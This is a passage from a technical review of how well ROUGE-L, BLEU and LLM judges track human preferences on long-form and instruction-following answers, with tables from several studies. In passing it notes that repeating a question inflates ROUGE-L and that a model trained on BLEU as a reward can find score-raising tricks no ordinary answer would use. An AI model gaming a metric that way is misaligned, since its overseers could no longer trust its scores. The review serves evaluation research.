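Repeating the question beat both earlier systems on the validation questions. On the test questions, it beat RAG and came close to BART + DPR. Repetition works because the references usually mention the things the question asks about. ROUGE-L also allows gaps between matching words, so five copies of the question can match its words in almost any order. ROUGE-L exceeds token F1 in that row, probably only because the F1 script deletes articles and punctuation before scoring.

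Repeating the question five times gets a higher ROUGE-L score than RAG's 0.161, so RAG's score is no evidence that it answers questions. This doesn't prove that RAG's answers are bad, because nobody asked people to compare them with the repeated question. It also leaves open whether ROUGE-L ranks sincere attempts correctly, since a metric that can be fooled by a trick might still work on outputs that don't use one.

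Settling that requires human comparisons, and Krishna and colleagues collected some. Volunteers, most of them graduate students in computer science, saw the system's answer beside the longest human answer. They preferred the human answer in 68% of cases and the system's in 14%, and called the rest ties. But the system scored higher on ROUGE-L, with 0.244 against 0.212 for the human answers. This is better evidence against ROUGE-L than the lower bounds, because both texts were real attempts to answer. The human answer was at a slight disadvantage, since it had one fewer reference to match. It scored slightly higher than the system's on token F1, so the conclusion again depends on the variant.

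In another comparison, ROUGE-L and the volunteers agreed. When the researchers replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia, ROUGE-L fell only from 0.244 to 0.242. The volunteers also saw little difference, with 40% preferring the answers based on real retrieval, 33% preferring those based on random paragraphs and 27% undecided. The system was not using what it retrieved. But this agreement is weak evidence for ROUGE-L, because its scores on ELI5 are so close together that it would miss many real differences.

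Human answers to the same question overlap very little. Even the best-matching pair out of about a dozen reaches only 0.262. This may be partly because forum users can read the existing answers before writing their own and may try to add something new. Answers from other threads provide a rough check. At least 81% of the validation questions have a paraphrase in the training data, and the best-matching answer to any of the seven most similar training questions scored 0.285. Answers written independently might therefore overlap a little more, but even an answer picked for its overlap scores less than 0.09 higher than simply repeating the question.

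### Preferences of experts and crowd workers

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested ROUGE-L and other scores on a much larger set of human preferences. The set combines Krishna and colleagues' ratings, ratings from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions through web search, and new judgements from experts hired for the study. It contains 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, 854 of coherence and 469 of factuality. The table shows pairwise accuracy for overall quality.

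| Method | Experts (129 pairs) | WebGPT, human against model (637) | WebGPT, two models (1,923) | Krishna, human against model (419) | Krishna, two models (370) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Pick the longer answer | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Longformer, trained on preferences | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3 (curie), trained on preferences | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
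| Agreement between two people | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 | – | – |

Weighted by the number of pairs, ROUGE-L is right about 52% of the time, compared with about 56% for picking the longer answer and 60% for the Longformer. ROUGE-L's worst result, 0.43, is the reversal described above, measured on the same ratings.

ROUGE-L did no better on single aspects of quality, with accuracies from 0.46 to 0.54 for coherence and from 0.40 to 0.51 for factuality. QAFactEval, a more specialised metric that checks an answer against evidence documents, reached 0.69 on factuality in the WebGPT data but only 0.50 to 0.54 on overall quality. Length can also mislead, since WebGPT's graders preferred the shorter answer in 62% of pairs when they compared human and model answers for coherence.

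The researchers trained the Longformer and the GPT-3 model on about 9,000 WebGPT comparisons, so neither is an LLM judge in the usual sense. Xu and colleagues tried prompting only in a small pilot. They gave text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, two worked examples and asked it to choose the better answer in 49 pairs on which all the experts agreed. It matched the experts in 40. These were the clear cases, so the result can't be compared with ROUGE-L's 0.58.

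*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) later made a fairer comparison by running newer judges on the expert data. GPT-4o matched the experts in 70% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 69% and Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, in 74%. All three beat ROUGE-L by more than ten points. But always picking the longer answer scores 68%, and the set is so small that a difference of a few points means little. The judges may still be doing more than measuring length. Experts valued complete answers, which tend to be longer, so a judge that favours completeness will often pick the longer answer too.

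The experts often disagreed with each other. Xu and colleagues hired 13 of them in seven fields, and each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Given two explanations of how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once, one physicist rejected the one that compared sound to ocean waves, because water waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. Another preferred it because the comparison made the idea easy to picture. They weighed accuracy and clarity differently, so no single score for overall quality can match both preferences.

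Experts and crowd workers also gave different reasons for their preferences. In samples of 50 written justifications from each group, experts mentioned factuality 36 times and WebGPT's crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 cases for experts and 6 for crowd workers. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. Of these three qualities, only completeness has a plausible connection with word overlap.

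The forum answers used as references were also no longer reliably better than model answers. When the experts compared a popular forum answer with one by text-davinci-002, another GPT-3 model, they chose the model's answer 62% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer. In 2021, people had clearly preferred the forum's answers to those from Krishna and colleagues' system. By the time of this study, a higher ROUGE-L score on ELI5 often meant that an answer was closer to the one an expert would have rejected.

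### A linear model that matches the judges

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. The preferences came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots; Xu and colleagues' collection; and SHP-2, a set of Reddit and Stack Exchange answers. They used an LLM to filter out prompts that did not call for a long factual explanation.

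The preferences in SHP-2 come from votes. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the later one counts as preferred. Votes are a noisy measure of quality. Xu and colleagues' experts preferred the more popular of two human answers only 62% of the time. A judge whose agreement with the votes is well below 100% may therefore be disagreeing for good reasons.

Jahan and colleagues drew a sample of 5,074 pairs and scored every answer on nine features. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear model that turns differences in the features into a probability:

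P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)))

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two answers' scores on feature k, and wₖ is the weight the model learns for it. Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest weights, followed by conciseness (0.17), use of examples (0.12), fluency (0.09), factuality (0.05) and specificity (0.04). The weight for grammar was slightly negative (−0.04), and the weight for relevance was clearly negative (−0.31). Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers get high relevance scores without pleasing people. The low weight for factuality contrasts with the experts' justifications and may reflect how rarely voters check facts.

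| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear model on nine features | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.683 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o, with definitions of the nine features | 0.698 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the same sample | 0.664 |

The test set had roughly 1,400 pairs, so differences of a point or so are within the margin of error. The linear model has the advantage that anyone can see why it ranked one answer above another, but it still depends on LLMs. Prompts in the style of G-Eval produced the scores for coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency, and LLMs also helped to score factuality and the use of examples. The result shows that asking an LLM several narrow questions and adding up the answers with fixed weights works about as well as asking it which answer is better. No simple word count came close to this performance in Xu and colleagues' larger datasets.

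### Order, length, cycles and typing errors

Unlike LLM judges, overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L give an answer the same score wherever it appears in a prompt, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C. Jahan and colleagues tested their three judges for position effects and inconsistent rankings, but none of the judges is a current model, so the size of each effect may have changed.

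Swapping the two answers to test for position bias raised accuracy by 0.5 points for GPT-4o and lowered it by 2.0 points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama. These figures probably understate the bias, because changes that correct errors offset changes that introduce them. If a judge changed its choice in 20 of 100 pairs after the swap, correcting 10 errors and introducing 10, its accuracy would stay the same even though a fifth of its choices depended on the order. The share of changed choices would be a better measure.

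The verbosity bias analysis covers pairs where a judge contradicted the human preference. In these pairs, GPT-4o chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Gemini's split was 248 to 184, and Llama's was 232 to 199, which is close enough to even that it could be chance. If people usually preferred the longer answer, random errors would mostly favour the shorter one, and GPT-4o's bias would be larger than it looks. If people usually preferred the shorter answer, random errors would account for some of the imbalance.

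A judge's choices are intransitive if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o's choices were intransitive in 4.7% of the cases tested, Llama's in 12.2% and Gemini's in 15.3%. Random choices would be intransitive in at least a quarter of cases, depending on which triples one counts. When a study ranks several systems by pairwise judging, these cycles can make the ranking depend on which pairs it compared. Grading each answer separately prevents such cycles.

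The last test used two programs to alter the answers. Replacing important words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, and inserting, deleting or swapping letters lowered it by 10.7%. The researchers had tuned both programs to fool a small ModernBERT classifier, not GPT-4o. The misspelling test is harsh because the human preferences came from the clean texts, and a reader might reasonably mark down an answer full of typing errors. ROUGE-L has the same weakness because misspelled or replaced words no longer match the reference.

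Jahan and colleagues say their linear model is free of position and verbosity bias. It has no position bias because swapping the answers only reverses the sign of every difference. The claim about verbosity is less certain, because the completeness scores come from an LLM that may score longer answers higher.

### Graders who follow a reference

The forum answers in ELI5 were not written to serve as reference answers, and the experts who compared answers for Xu and colleagues saw no reference. ROUGE-L might do better with approved references that the human graders also use. Fan and colleagues collected 7,323 comparisons under these conditions, covering 1,618 questions in English and Chinese. The English questions come from recent ELI5 threads and the Chinese ones from mock and postgraduate entrance examinations. Experts checked that each reference covered the points an answer needs. Graders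 then listed the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers and chose the answer that contained more of it, or declared a tie.

This resembles the procedure that helped ROUGE-1 rank first on the REALSumm summaries. Fan and colleagues also used ROUGE-1, and the table lists its accuracy alongside that of other methods.

| Method | English | Chinese | English, no ties | Chinese, no ties |
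|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.555 | 0.497 | 0.575 | 0.538 |
| Pick the longer answer | 0.428 | 0.526 | 0.427 | 0.569 |
| GPT-4o | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.663 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5 | 0.648 | 0.601 | – | – |
| Auto-J (a model trained to judge) | 0.668 | 0.519 | 0.700 | 0.573 |
| Separate human graders | 0.833 | 0.765 | – | – |

ROUGE-1 did only slightly better than chance, even though the graders were looking for shared content. A likely reason is that Fan and colleagues deliberately paired human answers that had similar votes or marks, and paired model answers from two systems of similar strength. Both answers in a pair tend to use the topic's vocabulary, so word overlap barely distinguishes them. They also used GPT-4o to clean up and paraphrase the human answers, which changes the words that ROUGE-1 counts.

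The judges did better but remained far behind people. Part of the gap comes from ties, which the judges hardly ever declared. Fan and colleagues count a judgement as correct only if it matches the graders' exactly, ties included, as Chen and colleagues do in their own benchmark. Of the seven general-purpose models whose ties Fan's team analysed, GPT-4o recognised the most, but only 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones. Without ties, GPT-4o's lead over ROUGE-1 grows from about 6 to 9 points in English and from 4 to 8 in Chinese.

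Other errors came from misreading the reference. For a question about how police track a fugitive, GPT-4o marked down an answer for mentioning credit cards, saying the reference called this method ineffective, but the reference doesn't mention credit cards. Judges also disagreed with each other. On the English questions, Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.43 between GPT-4o and o1-mini but only 0.06 between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. So whether a paper finds that ROUGE agrees with "an LLM judge" may depend on which judge it uses.

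### Where the disagreement comes from

System averages can hide these problems or make them obvious. The averages agreed closely in *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of open-ended questions about local knowledge. For text questions, the ROUGE-L and BLEU averages correlated with human judgements of correctness at above 0.85, and a Llama 3.3 judge's averages mostly at above 0.95. For individual answers, the LLM judges correlated with human judgements at about 0.6 to 0.8, consistently higher than the other metrics. Overlap metrics probably suit questions about local facts because a correct answer has to contain particular names or dates.

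A chatbot for staff questions at the software company SAP shows the opposite. In *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with LongT5, a small model they had trained on about 86,000 of the company's questions and answers. LongT5 scored much higher on BLEU (0.41 against 0.28) and nearly tied on ROUGE-L (0.49 against 0.50). Two LLM judges and a human expert all gave GPT-4 higher averages on readability, relevance, truthfulness and usability. The expert's usability scores were 4.11 for GPT-4 and 2.59 for LongT5. The judges' prompts included the same kind of reference answer that BLEU uses, so the reference alone can't explain the difference. LongT5 had learned the company's phrasing, which raised its BLEU score. The models date from 2023, and only one expert graded the answers. The judges' scores for individual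 answers also correlated poorly with the expert's, although their averages were similar.

For individual answers, a rough calculation shows how much of the disagreement between ROUGE-L and a judge is due to each. If a metric matches human preferences with accuracy m and a judge with accuracy j, and their errors are independent, they choose the same answer with probability

m · j + (1 − m)(1 − j)

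On Xu and colleagues' expert comparisons, ROUGE-L has an accuracy of 0.58 and GPT-4o has an accuracy of 0.70, so they should agree on about 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. If GPT-4o matched the experts as well as a second expert does, at 0.80, agreement would rise only to 55%. If ROUGE-L reached 0.80 instead, agreement would rise to 62%. Errors by both lower agreement, but ROUGE-L's errors lower it much more. Even if both reached 0.80, they would agree on only 68% of pairs, because people disagree about which long answer is better.

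The errors may not be independent, because ROUGE-L on ELI5 rises as answers get longer and GPT-4o, when it errs, tends to pick the longer answer. Agreement well above 53% on such pairs could therefore come from a shared bias towards length.

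## One study of short and long answers: twenty instruction-following tasks

Comparing studies of local facts, staff questions and forum explanations can't isolate the effect of answer length, because the studies differ in many other ways. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, tested ROUGE-L and GPT-4 on short and long answers from the same models, using the same human graders for both.

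The study used 20 tasks from Natural Instructions v2, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks with written instructions and reference answers. Thirteen call for a short answer, such as a label or a name, and seven for a longer one, though typically only a title, a rewritten question or a sentence. The researchers trained three models of 6.7 to 13 billion parameters to follow instructions in English, Swedish or both, using GPT-3.5 to translate the data into Swedish. Each trained model then answered 15 questions per task, for a total of 3,600 answers.

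Three bilingual evaluators graded every answer from 1 to 3 for naturalness, relatedness and correctness. GPT-4 received the same instructions and had to write out its reasoning before grading. The analysis focuses on correctness, which the researchers considered the most important criterion. GPT-4's grades were also closest to the human grades on correctness. The human score is the grade that at least two evaluators chose, or 2 if all three disagreed.

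The evaluators were told to use their own judgement, but they could see the reference answers. As with the REALSumm summaries, this favours any method that compares an answer with the reference, whether by word overlap or with an LLM.

### Giving credit for ties

With only three grades to choose from, people gave both answers the same grade in 55.7% of the English pairs. In one task they gave every answer the lowest grade. The study's rank correlations exclude that task because a correlation is undefined when the grades are all the same.

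The version of pairwise accuracy by Deutsch and colleagues, which credits correctly predicted ties, avoids this problem:

accuracy = (C + T) / N

Here C is the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, T is the number that are tied according to both, and N is the total number of pairs. Because ROUGE-L scores seldom tie, tie calibration treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. It tries different values of ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

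Suppose people grade four answers 3, 3, 1 and 1, and their ROUGE-L scores are 0.62, 0.58, 0.20 and 0.17. ROUGE-L orders the four untied pairs correctly but misses both ties, for an accuracy of 4/6. If scores within ε = 0.05 of each other count as tied, it gets all six pairs right. With ε = 1, every pair becomes a tie and accuracy falls to 2/6.

In the English data, the best tie threshold was 0.061 for ROUGE-L and 0.133 for BERTScore. For GPT-4 it was zero, because its grades already tie often enough. Calibration makes a metric look slightly better than it is, because the same human grades are used to fit the threshold and to test the metric. It can also make ties inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.061, a score of 0.55 ties with both 0.50 and 0.60, but those two don't tie with each other.

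The measure also needs a different baseline from the usual 0.50, because a metric that calls every pair a tie gets a score equal to the share of pairs that people judged to be ties. That share was 0.534 for the English–German translations that Deutsch and colleagues examined, and it is 0.557 here.

### Short answers hold the average up

The table shows pairwise accuracy and Spearman's ρ for the English answers. The last column covers all 20 tasks and shows how much of the gap between the always-tie baseline of 0.557 and a perfect score each method closes.

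| Method | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long | ρ, short | ρ, long | Progress from always-tie to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with reference | 0.811 | 0.934 | 0.584 | 0.930 | 0.521 | 57% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.752 | 0.896 | 0.484 | 0.871 | 0.368 | 44% |
| BERTScore | 0.658 | 0.720 | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.452 | 23% |
| GPT-4 without reference | 0.622 | 0.688 | 0.499 | 0.625 | 0.338 | 15% |

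ROUGE-L comes second overall only because of the short tasks. On the long ones it has the lowest accuracy of the four, below BERTScore, which is third overall. If the collection had contained 13 long tasks and seven short ones, ROUGE-L would have averaged about 0.63, almost the same as BERTScore's 0.60.

Ties make the long-answer figures hard to interpret, because Doostmohammadi and colleagues report the tie share only for all 20 tasks together. People must have given equal grades to at least 39% of the long-answer pairs. With three grades and 15 answers per task, at least 30 of a task's 105 pairs must tie, and in one of the seven long tasks every answer got the lowest grade, so all the pairs tied. At that 39% minimum, GPT-4 with the reference gets 32% of the way from the always-tie metric's score to a perfect score, and ROUGE-L gets 16%. If the long tasks had the same tie share as the whole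 set, GPT-4 would beat the always-tie metric by less than three points, and the other three methods would score below it.

A calibrated metric can do worse than the always-tie baseline on the long tasks because the study uses one threshold for all tasks, and most of them are short. With a threshold fitted only to the long tasks, ROUGE-L would at least match the baseline. Its rank correlation of 0.37 suggests that it still tracks the quality of long answers to some extent.

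These correlations also limit how much ROUGE-L and GPT-4 can disagree. If a task had the average correlations for short answers, 0.87 and 0.93, the bound given earlier for three correlations would put the correlation between ROUGE-L and GPT-4 between 0.63 and 0.99, so the two would have to agree. With the long-answer averages, 0.37 and 0.52, it could be anywhere from −0.60 to 0.99, so researchers can't assume that either score can replace the other on long answers.

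GPT-4 with the reference was as accurate in Swedish as in English, scoring 0.93 on short answers and 0.60 on long ones. ROUGE-L fell to 0.82 on short answers and stayed at 0.48 on long ones. The Swedish models sometimes answered with a synonym of the right label, such as *sannolikt* ("probable") for *troligt* ("likely"), which an LLM can recognise but ROUGE-L can't. Noise from the machine translation may also have contributed.

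### Labels, speech topics and timid paraphrases

For tasks with the labels "True" and "False", ROUGE-L only checks for the right word, but in other tasks the labels share words. One task asks whether sentence B entails, contradicts or is neutral towards sentence A, with the labels "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any wrong label matches two of the three words and scores about 0.67. A correct answer can score lower, as when the reference is "A" and the model writes "A. Michael Jordan", which scores 0.50. Within one task the ranking is often still right, but an average over tasks mixes scores that mean different things. A model that always chose the wrong label would score about 0.67 on the entailment task and 0 on a True/False task.

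Some methods for checking short answers now avoid this defect and need little compute. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that its small model, trained to check answers against a reference, matched the correct verdict 99.7% of the time on ARC-Easy and 98.5% on MMLU, two multiple-choice tests. The model takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

Automatic scores fail on the free-form tasks for a different reason. In one task the model has to name the subject of a politician's speech. Suppose the speech is about bus fares for pensioners, the reference is "transportation", and the model writes "public transit for older people". Most people would accept the answer, but ROUGE-L is zero because it shares no words with the reference. In the study, ROUGE-L was lower than the human ratings on this task and correlated with them weakly to moderately. GPT-4, when given the reference,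 also graded lower than people did. Doostmohammadi and colleagues suggest that it relied too heavily on the reference and penalised answers that departed from it.

The paraphrase task produced the opposite error. The model must reword a question as much as possible without changing its answer. Changing "bring" to "take" in "Can I bring my mountain bike with me to this national park?" leaves 11 of the 12 words unchanged. That edit deserves a low score because it ignores the task's main demand, but GPT-4 often scored such edits highly, even with the reference in its prompt. It also scored outputs too high on two other tasks that ask the model to modify a sentence. ROUGE-L has the same weakness on these tasks because a copy of the input usually shares most of its words with a correct answer.

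So on the speech task both methods underrate good answers, and on the editing tasks both overrate bad ones. In such cases they agree because they share an error, which readers can't detect from a results table that lists only ROUGE-L and judge scores.

### Withholding the reference from the judge

When the researchers removed the reference from GPT-4's prompt, its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.69 on short English answers and from 0.58 to 0.50 on long ones. On long answers it was then about as good as ROUGE-L, with slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower rank correlation. GPT-4 can check a label by comparing it with the reference, but without one it has to solve the task itself, and it did worst where the task was hard. Its accuracy on long answers had less room to fall because it was already low.

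Most of the new errors without the reference were bad answers that GPT-4 graded too highly. With the reference, GPT-4 gave the lowest grade to 88% of the answers that people had graded 1, and the top grade to 81% of those they had graded 3. Without it, the figures were 65% and 84%. The share of bad answers graded too highly rose from 12% to 35%, while GPT-4 gave good answers the top grade slightly more often. An overall average hides part of this, since a judge that passes more bad answers also makes every system look better.

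The evaluators had seen the references, so some of the judge's advantage from seeing them too could come from sharing a source with the evaluators rather than from better judgement. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* by using new references, written by GPT-4o, that the human graders had never seen. They ran 11 open models as pairwise judges on five sets of human preferences. Using their own prompt, they found that the judges' accuracy averaged 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one.

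The wording of the prompt mattered. Two older prompts that include a reference but say little about how to use it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, about two points more than their versions without one. The better prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference and to compare how closely each answer matches the reference's quality. Asking only which answer was more similar to the reference gave 77.7%, so comparing answers with a reference, as ROUGE-L does, can work well when a model compares their meaning. Weak judges gained most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% with a basic prompt to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Part of the gain comes from giving judges knowledge that GPT-4o has and they lack.

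### Newer judges

All the answers Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested came from small models that got fewer than half the available marks for correctness. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so a judge has to compare answers that are closer in quality. Fifteen questions per task are too few to conclude much about any single task, and GPT-4 was the only judge. No one appears to have repeated the study with a current judge, but later studies have tested parts of its design.

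The closest study is *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026). Six systems answered 755 questions about perovskite solar cells in two to five sentences each. Han, Zhou and Yuan calculated the correct answers from 45,441 device records instead of relying on human opinion. The table gives Cohen's κ between the judge's verdicts and the calculated truth, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted.

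| Judge | κ with reference | κ without | Wrong answers accepted, with reference | Wrong answers accepted, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.09 | 10.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 17.0% | 58.0% |

A reference still makes a large difference to a strong judge. The generosity seen in GPT-4 is now clearest in the small judges. Without the reference, both gave first place to the system that looked nothing up, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted some wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones. Its overall estimate of accuracy, 23.0%, was close to the true 20.4% only because these errors partly cancelled out. The model was far too generous to one system that queried the database directly, accepting 46.6% of that system's wrong answers.

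The questions are an extreme case, because no judge could give the median efficiency of hundreds of devices from memory. Showing Claude the passages the systems had retrieved raised its κ only to 0.58, since eight passages aren't enough to confirm a statistic about a whole field. Retrieved text doesn't guarantee strict judging on more ordinary questions either. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. A GPT-5.4 judge that could read the retrieved text gave the chatbot's answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24. Agreement on individual answers was slight, with a κ of 0.14.

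A reference can also do harm, as the speech task suggested. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a judge could see while it looked for errors. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, showing the judge the article made its error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Showing the reference without the article was no better than showing only the summary being checked. A judge that treats the reference as complete may flag a true fact as an error because the reference leaves it out.

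Shi and colleagues found that references produced a gain on summaries, from 71.0% to 74.5%, but their judges were choosing the better of two summaries, which depends on coverage and style as well as accuracy. A reference is useful for showing what a good summary looks like, but it leaves out many true statements. For much longer texts, *RAVEL* (2026) found that a high-quality reference improved agreement with expert raters more than any other part of the judge's prompt.

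LLM judges don't always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) paired questions with references that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often graded by their own knowledge instead. This protects a good answer when the reference is wrong or out of date, but it is a fault when the reference is newer than the judge's training data. In that case ROUGE-L would at least score the answer against the newer reference, because it only compares the two texts.

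## Chat answers scored against model-written references

Shi and colleagues found that references written by GPT-4o made weaker LLM judges more accurate. Chang and colleagues found that, with good model-written references, BLEU also predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer almost as well as models trained for that purpose. This is the strongest evidence that word overlap can follow human preference on open-ended tasks. By contrast, ROUGE-L's accuracy is near chance when forum posts serve as references.

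### BLEU against the votes of chatbot users

The preferences come from a 2023 collection of Chatbot Arena conversations. Chang and colleagues sampled 900 of them, leaving out ties and very short or long texts. Nine language models then answered the same prompts to provide references. Some models refused some prompts, so the analysis covers the 889 prompts that all nine answered. The researchers scored both chatbot answers against one or more references and measured how often BLEU favored the answer the user chose.

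They compared BLEU with two reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give an answer a single score without a reference. They used the usual version of BLEU, which matches runs of up to four words, not BLEU-1.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
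| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results section, so BLEU trails that model by 1.4 or 3.4 points. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. BLEU's nine-point lead over the length rule is much too large to be due to chance.

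For ROUGE-L, the paper gives only a bar in a chart and a statement that its accuracy is comparable to BLEU's when Claude writes the single reference. That would put its accuracy at around 70%, compared with about 52% on the long answers that Xu and colleagues collected. The references don't explain all of that difference, because the questions and answers differ too. Picking the longer answer is also more accurate on the chat data (65% against 56%), which suggests these pairs are easier to tell apart.

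Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, gave higher accuracy than either alone, so the two must make some of their mistakes on different pairs.

### What makes a reference useful

BLEU did worse with reference answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a weak model, than the length rule did with no references. The good references came from 2024 and 2025 models, while the answers being scored came from chatbots from 2023 or earlier. The experiment doesn't show how well BLEU would evaluate the strongest current models, since no stronger model exists to write the references.

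Length matters as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, the gap in length between references and answers correlated with BLEU's accuracy at −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that unmatched word runs pile up as texts get longer and drown out the informative matches. The brevity penalty offers a more direct explanation. Suppose two answers of 100 and 130 words have equal precision. The table shows the factor by which the penalty multiplies their scores:

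| Reference length | Penalty, 100-word answer | Penalty, 130-word answer | Advantage of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.4 times |
| 450 words | 0.030 | 0.085 | 2.8 times |

With the 450-word reference, the shorter answer must have almost three times the longer answer's precision to score higher, so BLEU comes close to just picking the longer answer. Consistent with this, Gemini's 69.5% is closer to the length rule's 65.1% than Claude's result is.

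Accuracy rose as the researchers added references, up to five. More references give BLEU more wordings to match and more lengths to compare, since its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the answer. But the two-reference set contained references by Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude's was added fourth, so part of the rise may come from better references rather than more of them. Five references beat a single one by Claude or GPT-4o by about two points at most.

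The words an answer shares with the reference often reflect facts or formatting. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, with the answer in Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU had the same two language headings as the reference and the same figure, 6.1. Another prompt asked whether a financial adviser's promise of a 200% return was fraudulent, and required the verdict in JSON. Both answers correctly called it fraud, but only one used JSON. The scores were low, at 8.7 out of 100 for the JSON answer and 2.7 for the other, but they ranked the two correctly.

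In an appendix, Chang and colleagues tested BLEU's precision and brevity penalty separately, and neither alone reached high accuracy. They did not vary the length of the word runs, so we can't assume the 74.2% applies to BLEU-1.

In a larger analysis of 18,219 pairs, with Claude as the only reference writer, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. A likely reason is that a metric that compares strings finds no match between equivalent expressions such as "1/2" and "0.5". The software that splits text into words also handles equations badly, as well as languages that don't put spaces between words.

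Overlap metrics do worse in some kinds of chat. *Lexara-RF* (2026) evaluates assistants that use text and charts to answer questions about data. In that evaluation, the correlation with human judgement was 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore. Requests to such assistants are often underspecified, so several analyses can be legitimate answers, but a single reference covers only one.

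### BLEU as a training reward

Predicting preferences between finished answers is easier for a metric than serving as a training reward, because a model in training can find ways to raise its score that no ordinary answer would use. One example is repeating the question, which outscored two real systems on ELI5. Researchers have used BLEU as a reward since at least 2015, when Ranzato and colleagues trained text generators on it directly, according to *TensorBLEU* (2025). Later attempts resulted in unstable training and degraded text.

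Chang and colleagues tried again with newer models and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this study, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The rewards matter only relative to other answers to the same prompt, so it does no harm that a BLEU of 0.20 is good on one prompt and bad on another. The division by σ also has a cost: if the answers in a group differ only by noise, it enlarges the noise to the same scale as a real difference.

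The training data were 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, each with one reference. In the larger pool from which they came, people wrote 45% of the references and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers chose the hardest prompts, meaning those on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 on four benchmarks before training. It averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on random ones and 33.4 after training on the easiest.

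GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers on all four benchmarks. The table shows the average scores from the main runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation of the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
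| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
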